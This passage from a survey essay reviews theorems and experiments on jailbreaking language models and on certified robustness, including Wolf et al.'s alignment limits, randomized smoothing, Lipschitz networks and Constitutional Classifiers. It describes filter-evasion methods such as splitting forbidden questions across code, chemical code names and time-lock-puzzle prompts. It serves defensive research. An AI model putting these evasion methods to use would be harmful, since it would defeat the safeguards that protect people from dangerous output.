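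This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, which used a separate vector for every output token, but it rules out the claim that a short prompt can force any text. It offers little protection against harmful text, because most of the unreachable texts are gibberish, and natural text remained reachable at greater lengths than random strings did. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions will also usually accept any of a vast number of wordings.

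Similar results exist for a model's internal states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same state. Someone with access to the network's internals can also steer it by changing them directly as it runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) finds that real prompts can almost never reproduce the resulting states exactly. A prompt might still lead to the same words through a different state, so this doesn't show that steering can elicit behaviour that prompts cannot.

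### The cost of finding the input

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no practical way to find it. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length, made of real tokens, makes a given transformer give a particular answer, even for a single question. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds one in every case. They also proved that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers just by switching between prompts of limited length.

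It can be hard to tell whether a network is surjective. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that deciding this is NP-hard even for networks with only two layers and one output number. Deciding that such a network is *not* surjective is equivalent to proving that no input pushes the output past a limit, which is a basic verification task. For a transformer, by contrast, the fixed-point proof settles the question without any search.

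Hardness results like these shouldn't reassure a defender much, because they concern the worst case and, as Jiang and Haghtalab argue, an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful requests. In practice, searches for prompts have often succeeded. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues found short trigger phrases that made language models produce offensive text. Researchers call such a phrase universal if it works across many inputs. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings that had a similar effect on models with safety training. More recently, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they attacked.

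An attacker's lack of knowledge can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Attackers must already know an exact output to force it, so they can't use this method to extract private data or technical secrets. But many attacks aim only to force a cooperative opening, which the attacker already knows how to write, and the model may then supply the rest.

### Prompts as evidence about the speaker

Other researchers have tried to prove directly that prompts can always defeat safety training. The most developed attempt comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the language model as a mixture of two simpler ones:

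$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem requires three things:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- Text written by P₋ is recognizable. Each further sentence drawn from it raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average.

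For any margin η, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + η. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

The bad component, P₋, is at first very unlikely to be the source of the text, but each sentence in its style multiplies the odds that it is. The model continues the text as the more likely of the two components would, so enough of these sentences make it behave like P₋.

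Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 20 (α is about two in a billion), β = 10 and η = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If more safety training makes α a thousand times smaller, the formula's result rises by only 0.7 of a sentence.

Common safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't remove the vulnerability. If a preset instruction tells the model to behave well, the attacker must add text in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh them. Generating n responses and keeping the best one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs.

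To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from this copy turned the safety-trained model's average behaviour negative after roughly three sentences, as their fitted curve predicted. A preset instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times larger after safety training than before. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

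The theorem's strongest assumption is that the model contains a component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains recognizable indefinitely. People often leave this out when they summarize the theorem as saying that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with a probability above zero. Almost every language model gives every sentence some tiny probability, but this doesn't mean that it contains such a component. The assumption is plausible for attitudes and tone, which the experiments measured (agreeableness and hostility to immigration). It is less clear that it holds for, say, detailed instructions for making a weapon.

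The theorem stops applying to an updated model only if the update removes the bad component or makes it unrecognizable. If the update only makes the component rarer, the theorem still applies, though the prompt may need to be slightly longer. A strict limit on prompt length could help in principle, but not if three sentences are enough. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes in the model's internals while it runs, and Wolf and colleagues suggest such interventions as a possible defense.

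### The statistical argument

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) adapt the geometric reasoning behind the isoperimetric theorem to jailbreaks. They split a prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (how the request is phrased). The attacker may change only the query. For a given harmful concept, the model assigns probabilities to n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and these probabilities define a point in a high-dimensional space. The attacker wins if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. This threshold can be small because an attacker can ask repeatedly.

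Suppose that rewording the request can move the point a distance t towards the harmful zone. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

$$1 - D\left(1 - \Phi\big(a + t\sqrt{n-1}\big)\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which approaches 1 for large values. The value of a is large when the share of harmful answers among the n answers is clearly greater than p. D measures how densely trained models cluster in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread. It plays the same role as V in the sphere bound.

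The argument has the same weakness as that bound. Safety training is meant to concentrate models' outputs on refusals, and if it succeeds, D can be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues also assume that harmful answers keep some probability after safety training, and that rewording can move the model in the harmful direction. Both assumptions are reasonable for the models they studied, but they come close to assuming the conclusion. The word "unavoidable" in the theorem's title is therefore too strong.

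Su and colleagues used their theory to make a model harder to attack. Safety training usually penalizes a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which may preserve harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead penalized drift from the earlier version's response to the same request plus a reminder to be safe. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate of 11 kinds of prompt fell from 42% to 37%. On another set, AdvBench, it fell from 28% to 21%. A helpfulness score also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6. The theorem would still apply unless an update removed the harmful answers or concentrated the model's responses very tightly on safe ones.

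### The diagonal argument

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that for some language models no classifier can detect jailbreaks with arbitrarily good accuracy. They compare their proof to Cantor's diagonal argument, which takes any list of infinite sequences and constructs one that is missing from it. Their proof starts with the most powerful model that an attacker can jailbreak, where "powerful" covers both accuracy and good behaviour. If a perfect classifier existed for this model, the two could be combined so that the model gave a safe refusal whenever the classifier detected a jailbreak. The combination would be more powerful than the original, which was supposed to be the most powerful, so the classifier can't exist.

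The proof doesn't work as it stands. It assumes that a most powerful jailbreakable model exists, but there might always be a more powerful one, just as there is no largest number. Also, if the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined model, so it can be more powerful than every jailbreakable model without contradiction.

Rao and colleagues have a more persuasive informal point, which is that people don't agree on a fixed definition of good behaviour, and a classifier can't be perfect without one. Their argument wouldn't rule out a defence that keeps changing in any case. They consider known attacks fairly easy to prevent, and recommend that developers search for new ones and patch them before malicious users find them. (A second theorem, that weaker models can't catch every jailbreak of a stronger one, concerns separate filters.)

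### The incompleteness argument

Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that every fixed set of guardrails misses some adversarial prompt. The argument draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. If a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many of them, because only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter. If a checker could prove this statement for one forbidden prompt, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. That program would need to contain little more than the number n, which takes only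 about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker proved. So when n is large, the checker can never prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, even where it is true.

The fact the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block the prompt without using that fact. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing a certain word forbids infinitely many prompts. A trivial program enforces it perfectly, even though the incompleteness theorem applies to it too. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion that some attack always gets through. That would require showing that harmfulness itself is impossible to check, perhaps because language is so ambiguous. Vassilev gives many examples of such ambiguity, but they aren't part of the proof.

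Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would enforce the policy exactly. Such a list would be too long for anyone to compile, but incompleteness does not rule it out.

Even if the conclusion were right, it would apply to only one fixed set of guardrails at a time. Vassilev recommends adding guardrails as new attacks are found, because a prompt that gets past the old set may fail against the new one. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reply to Vassilev that a series of updates can eventually block every attack in a finite class, if testing keeps finding the remaining attacks and the repairs work and last.

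## The case that a stated class can be closed by proof

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated class, including those that nobody has invented yet, changes a network's answer on a particular input. Testing can't give that assurance. For example, the backdoored network that Goldwasser and colleagues described passes every feasible test, but every input has an adversarial example close by, so no valid certificate could exist for the network at that distance.

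The impossibility arguments do not rule out certificates. The isoperimetric theorem limits how many inputs can have a certificate, but only if the data are spread out. Surjectivity does not conflict with a certificate for the neighbourhood of one input, because it concerns inputs that may be far from ordinary data.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but it may be guaranteed to withstand only tiny perturbations.

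### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It works with any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard guarantee, which covers changes to the input up to a certain straight-line (ℓ2) distance.

1. Add random noise to every number in the input. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
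2. Run the classifier on many such copies. The most common answer, A, becomes the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the votes, work out a lower bound p_A on the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer A, and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other answer.
4. Compute the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. No change shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.5 × 2.56 / 2, or about 0.64.

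The proof works by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that could have produced these votes. That classifier divides the space with a flat cut at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the input's side, the cut must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, which is a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the input by 0.64, the noisy copies are centred on the cut and the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same votes can tolerate at least as large a move. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

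The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius. But the noise points in a random direction, and only the small part along the attacker's direction matters.

Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with p_B set to 1 − p_A. If the lower bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same answer, the procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.2σ, and ten times as many copies raise that limit only to about 3.8σ.

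An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so its votes on the noisy copies are too divided to certify much robustness. One remedy is to train it on noisy pictures. Another is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it, but the cleaned pictures differ somewhat from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues searched for noise that made the cleaned pictures especially misleading and trained the classifier on those pictures (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025).

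Raising the noise level σ allows larger certified radii but destroys more detail in the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to set the noise level for each input. The proof requires that level to be constant around the input, so the method certifies the second classifier's output as well, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvements over earlier methods that vary the noise by input were 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. The method requires about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

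### Bound propagation

Unlike smoothing, which doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, bound propagation uses the network's weights. It starts with the range of values each input number can take under attack, then computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take. If the lowest possible score of the current answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer, no attack in the class can succeed.

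The ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Suppose that an input x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, that two neurons both compute x + 1, and that the network answers "yes" if the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.1, is above zero. The score is always 0.1, so no attack can work. But with simple ranges, each neuron can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, so the score could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, and the proof fails because that range extends below zero. Linear bounds solve this problem by recording how each neuron depends on x, so the two terms cancel.

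Real networks also have neurons that output zero below a threshold. If a neuron's input range includes the threshold, a linear bound is only approximate. The verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and keep splitting until it has settled every case. This makes the method exact, but 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a verifier that combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting, and a training method that makes networks easier to verify. The experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, whose images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 neurons. This limit is a large part of why smoothing became popular.

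### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

It is also possible to design a network so that the proof is easy. Suppose a network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, and its top score leads the runner-up by M. Its answer then can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee involves no sampling.

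Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper limit. For an ordinary network, this limit is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a limit of about 3,300, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Lipschitz networks use layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps the limit at 1 however many layers there are. Many of these layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

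A large lead doesn't show that a network is robust if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A Lipschitz network still has to be trained to produce large leads, because with the usual training its certificates may be valid but have radii close to zero.

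Smoothing uses the same idea. After averaging over the noise, Φ⁻¹ of each vote probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier. The difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, which gives the formula for R.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to 2 billion parameters and found that larger networks kept doing better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised the share of pictures certified at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This fits the law of robustness, and even the largest network has fewer parameters than Bubeck and Sellke estimate are needed for ImageNet.

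These networks don't use attention, which has no Lipschitz constant. Its output depends on products of the input with itself, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

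Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The figures below are among the best from 2025 and 2026. All use ℓ2 distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
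|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Same, trained for a larger radius | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
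| ImageNet | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Same | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Same, with more noise | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

Progress on ImageNet has been fast. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slower, at least with the fairly small classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues used. At radius 0.5, a 2019 smoothing method, with 63.4%, still does slightly better than theirs.

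Smoothing is far ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, probably in part because it can use large pretrained classifiers and diffusion models. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% figure could be off by about 9 points either way, but the gap is much larger than that.

These results also show that CIFAR-10 pictures don't meet the condition of the theorem behind the claim that vulnerable inputs are unavoidable. If the classes filled the cube of possible images evenly, the isoperimetric bound would leave almost no safe points at a distance of 1 in at least nine of the ten classes. Yet smoothing certifies 46.6% of test pictures as correct and safe at that distance.

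### Certificates for patches and text

For patches, robustness can be proved by counting votes. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, the classifier looks at one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time and votes on each strip. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at each pixel column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide then overlaps 50 of the 224 strips. At worst, it switches all 50 votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100. If the lead is more than 100 votes, the patch therefore can't change the answer, whatever it shows and wherever it is. The drawback is that the classifier must recognize objects from thin strips. The class also excludes a second patch or a larger one.

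For text, researchers measure the size of an attack by the number of tokens added or altered, because text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, defends against attackers who add up to a fixed number of tokens to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. When an attacker adds 20 tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags that version, the attack fails regardless of which tokens were added.

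The guarantee therefore depends on whether the filter detects the original harmful prompt, as Majumdar and Chavan note. The proof does not prevent an attacker from finding a harmful request that the filter misses even without added tokens, for example by rewording a request.

The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter has to check 21 versions of the prompt. If the attacker can insert up to three anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, it has to check 166,751. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake.

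Lipschitz certificates exist for text too. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures the distance between two texts by how many edits turn one into the other. One run of the model then certifies a number of edits below which the answer cannot change. This works for text classifiers, which are a much easier case than a chatbot that writes long answers.

### What the certificates leave out

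The most common objection is that certificates cover only the stated class, and that the class is too small to matter. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, an attacker can change 100 values by 25 levels each on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 values by 8. But a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by one level exceeds the radius. A sticker or a crop usually exceeds it by far more.

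An ℓ2 certificate is also weak evidence of robustness to the most studied class of attacks, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Covering ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, well above the CIFAR-10 radii in the table. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the same problem in software that detects network attacks. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 covered changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, while the attacks of interest started at 0.05.

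Researchers can also certify other classes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise to protect differently shaped regions, though it also mentions negative results about what smoothing can achieve. Certificates are also conservative. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that classifiers often withstand changes at least twice as large as the certified radius. In its own experiments, on models that predict quantities, the average ratio was 3.4. But these ratios rely on attacks to estimate where the models fail, so the extra margin isn't proven.

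A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a classifier that confidently mistakes a lorry for a car may have a certificate for that mistake. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires known labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. The system can still compute a certificate for each input. The user then knows that if someone altered the input by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same answer.

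Finally, many inputs have no useful certificate. Even in the best ImageNet result at radius 1, about a third of images are either misclassified or uncertified.

### Cost and mistakes in the certifier

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight certificate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, but only 0.15 seconds to get an answer without a certificate, because 100 noisy copies were enough. In that faster mode, however, an attacker can shift the input, even within the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied and the system keeps abstaining.

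Faster methods give a weaker guarantee or certify fewer pictures. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs with a calculation, which makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the calculation treats most of the network as linear near the input, so the result is better understood as an estimate than a strict proof. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster on ImageNet than smoothing with diffusion models but certifies fewer pictures. Lipschitz networks avoid this tradeoff, since their certificates need almost no computation once the network is trained.

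Programs that issue certificates can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

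Rounding is another risk, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about Hu and colleagues' network, which uses low-precision arithmetic in training. These are problems with particular programs, and programmers can fix them. Tobler and colleagues later wrote a certifier whose correctness a computer has checked.

### Why robust training is harder than attacking

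Exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so any exact method will probably be very slow on some of them. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the difficulty of attack and defence. They proved that the attacker's problem, deciding whether *some* allowed change fools the network, is NP-complete. Someone training a robust network has to decide whether *some* setting of the weights makes *every* allowed change fail.

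This second question is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even if the network only has to be robust on one input. Most computer scientists believe such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest this is why attacks have so often beaten defences.

That explanation is plausible but far from established. The proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, and it restricts which weights are allowed, because setting them all to zero would make a network perfectly robust but useless. Attacking is also hard in the worst case, yet attackers regularly succeed. Certified defences mostly avoid the problem by using classifiers whose robustness is easy to prove.

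Marro and Lombardi also show that a defence can reverse the asymmetry by acting when the input arrives. Their system, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and rejects the input if a change of up to ε would alter its label. If an attacker changes a picture by less than ε and this alters its label, the system rejects the changed picture because the original is within ε and has a different label. To succeed, the attacker must change the picture by more than ε and find a wrong label that is itself robust, which is a Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem.

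The defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the system also rejects any legitimate input that lies close to a decision boundary. Ordinary attacks can instead estimate the distance to the nearest boundary with less computation. On small networks, a pool of seven attacks overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average, but an overestimate can't serve as a certificate because the boundary may be closer than estimated.

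### Learning a robust classifier from examples

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can require far more data than learning an ordinary one, as Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018. In their simplest case, there are two classes, and each of an input's d numbers contains a weak signal of the correct label and much stronger noise. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, because the weak signals add up across all the numbers. But if an attacker can change each number by a fixed small amount, the learner needs roughly √d examples. With many fewer, no training method does much better than guessing against this attacker.

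The reason comes from the linear classifier, where the attacker's power is ε times the total size of the weights. When a classifier is learned from one example, its weights are mostly that example's noise. This noise largely cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of it at once. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise in the weights, which reduces the attacker's power.

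Experiments also suggest that robustness needs more data. Hu and colleagues trained networks of the same size with and without extra pictures from an image generator. On CIFAR-10, the extra pictures raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. The gains may not continue for long, since Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

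A more general question is how many examples are enough whatever the data and whatever the attack class. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, settled this for problems with two labels. Their answer depends on the VC dimension v of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, then the number of examples needed to get the error rate under attack below η, with a probability of at least 1 − q, is at most of the order

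$$\frac{v + \log(1/q)}{\eta}$$

This is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Omar Montasser independently proved the same result slightly earlier.

Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with this. The formula gives a number of examples that is enough even for the least favourable data. For linear classifiers v is about d, so that number is about d even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues studied data that are unusually easy to learn from without an attacker. Requiring robustness raises the number of examples needed for such data, but it doesn't raise the worst-case number.

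The training method also matters. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied an idealized form of adversarial training, which picks the classifier in a family that makes the fewest errors on the training data under attack. They showed that it can fail on new data even if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. For some families, every method that must pick a single classifier from the family fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this problem by having several classifiers vote. They train each one by applying idealized adversarial training to a random subset of the training data, which includes each example with probability one half. The earlier guarantee could require exponentially more examples than theirs.

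The result concerns the amount of data needed and leaves the computational problem unsolved. The method assumes that the classifier that performs best under attack can be found for each subset of the data. For neural networks, this is the hard problem that Marro and Lombardi analysed. The method also can't make up for a poor family of classifiers. If even the best member is wrong under attack on 40% of inputs, the theorem guarantees only an error rate close to 40%.

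## The case for protecting the system and not only the network

Certificates are hard to extend to chatbots and to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and a web browser. Many security engineers therefore accept that attackers will sometimes fool the network, and use the rest of the system to make attacks difficult, visible or harmless. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much any customer can receive.

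### Classifiers around a chatbot

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two extra language models to guard Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. An input classifier checks the user's prompt. An output classifier scores the answer as Claude writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated prompts and answers on each topic, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new data.

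The defence targets universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers and can't check them, so an occasional leak is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some participants did extract harmful information. One apparent success came from a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

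The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the version with the small increase in refusals.

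*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the older design. In one, attackers split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, which evaded the input classifier. In the other, they had the model call chemicals by innocent names, such as food flavourings, which evaded an output classifier that wasn't shown the prompt. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Two related attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

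Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines both scores. Combining them helps because the two make fairly different mistakes.

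| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system has the lowest rate per query, but these counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Together, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. This combined rate is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, although the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

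Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The new design's savings in computing are much clearer.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. But experts working outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. These results therefore support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, and only for questions about weapons of mass destruction.

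### What a weaker filter cannot catch

A filter is practical only if it uses much less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a long series of calculations to open.

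1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle.
2. A language model normally makes random choices as it picks words. The attacker uses the puzzle to supply those choices, and so generates a prompt that looks innocent.
3. The guarded model works out which choices produced the prompt, opens the puzzle and follows the request.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the guarded model has no time to open the puzzle. Without opening it, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

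Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter with far more computing power fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key. The time-lock result might not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that developers would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy. The developers might as well use that filter in place of the original model.

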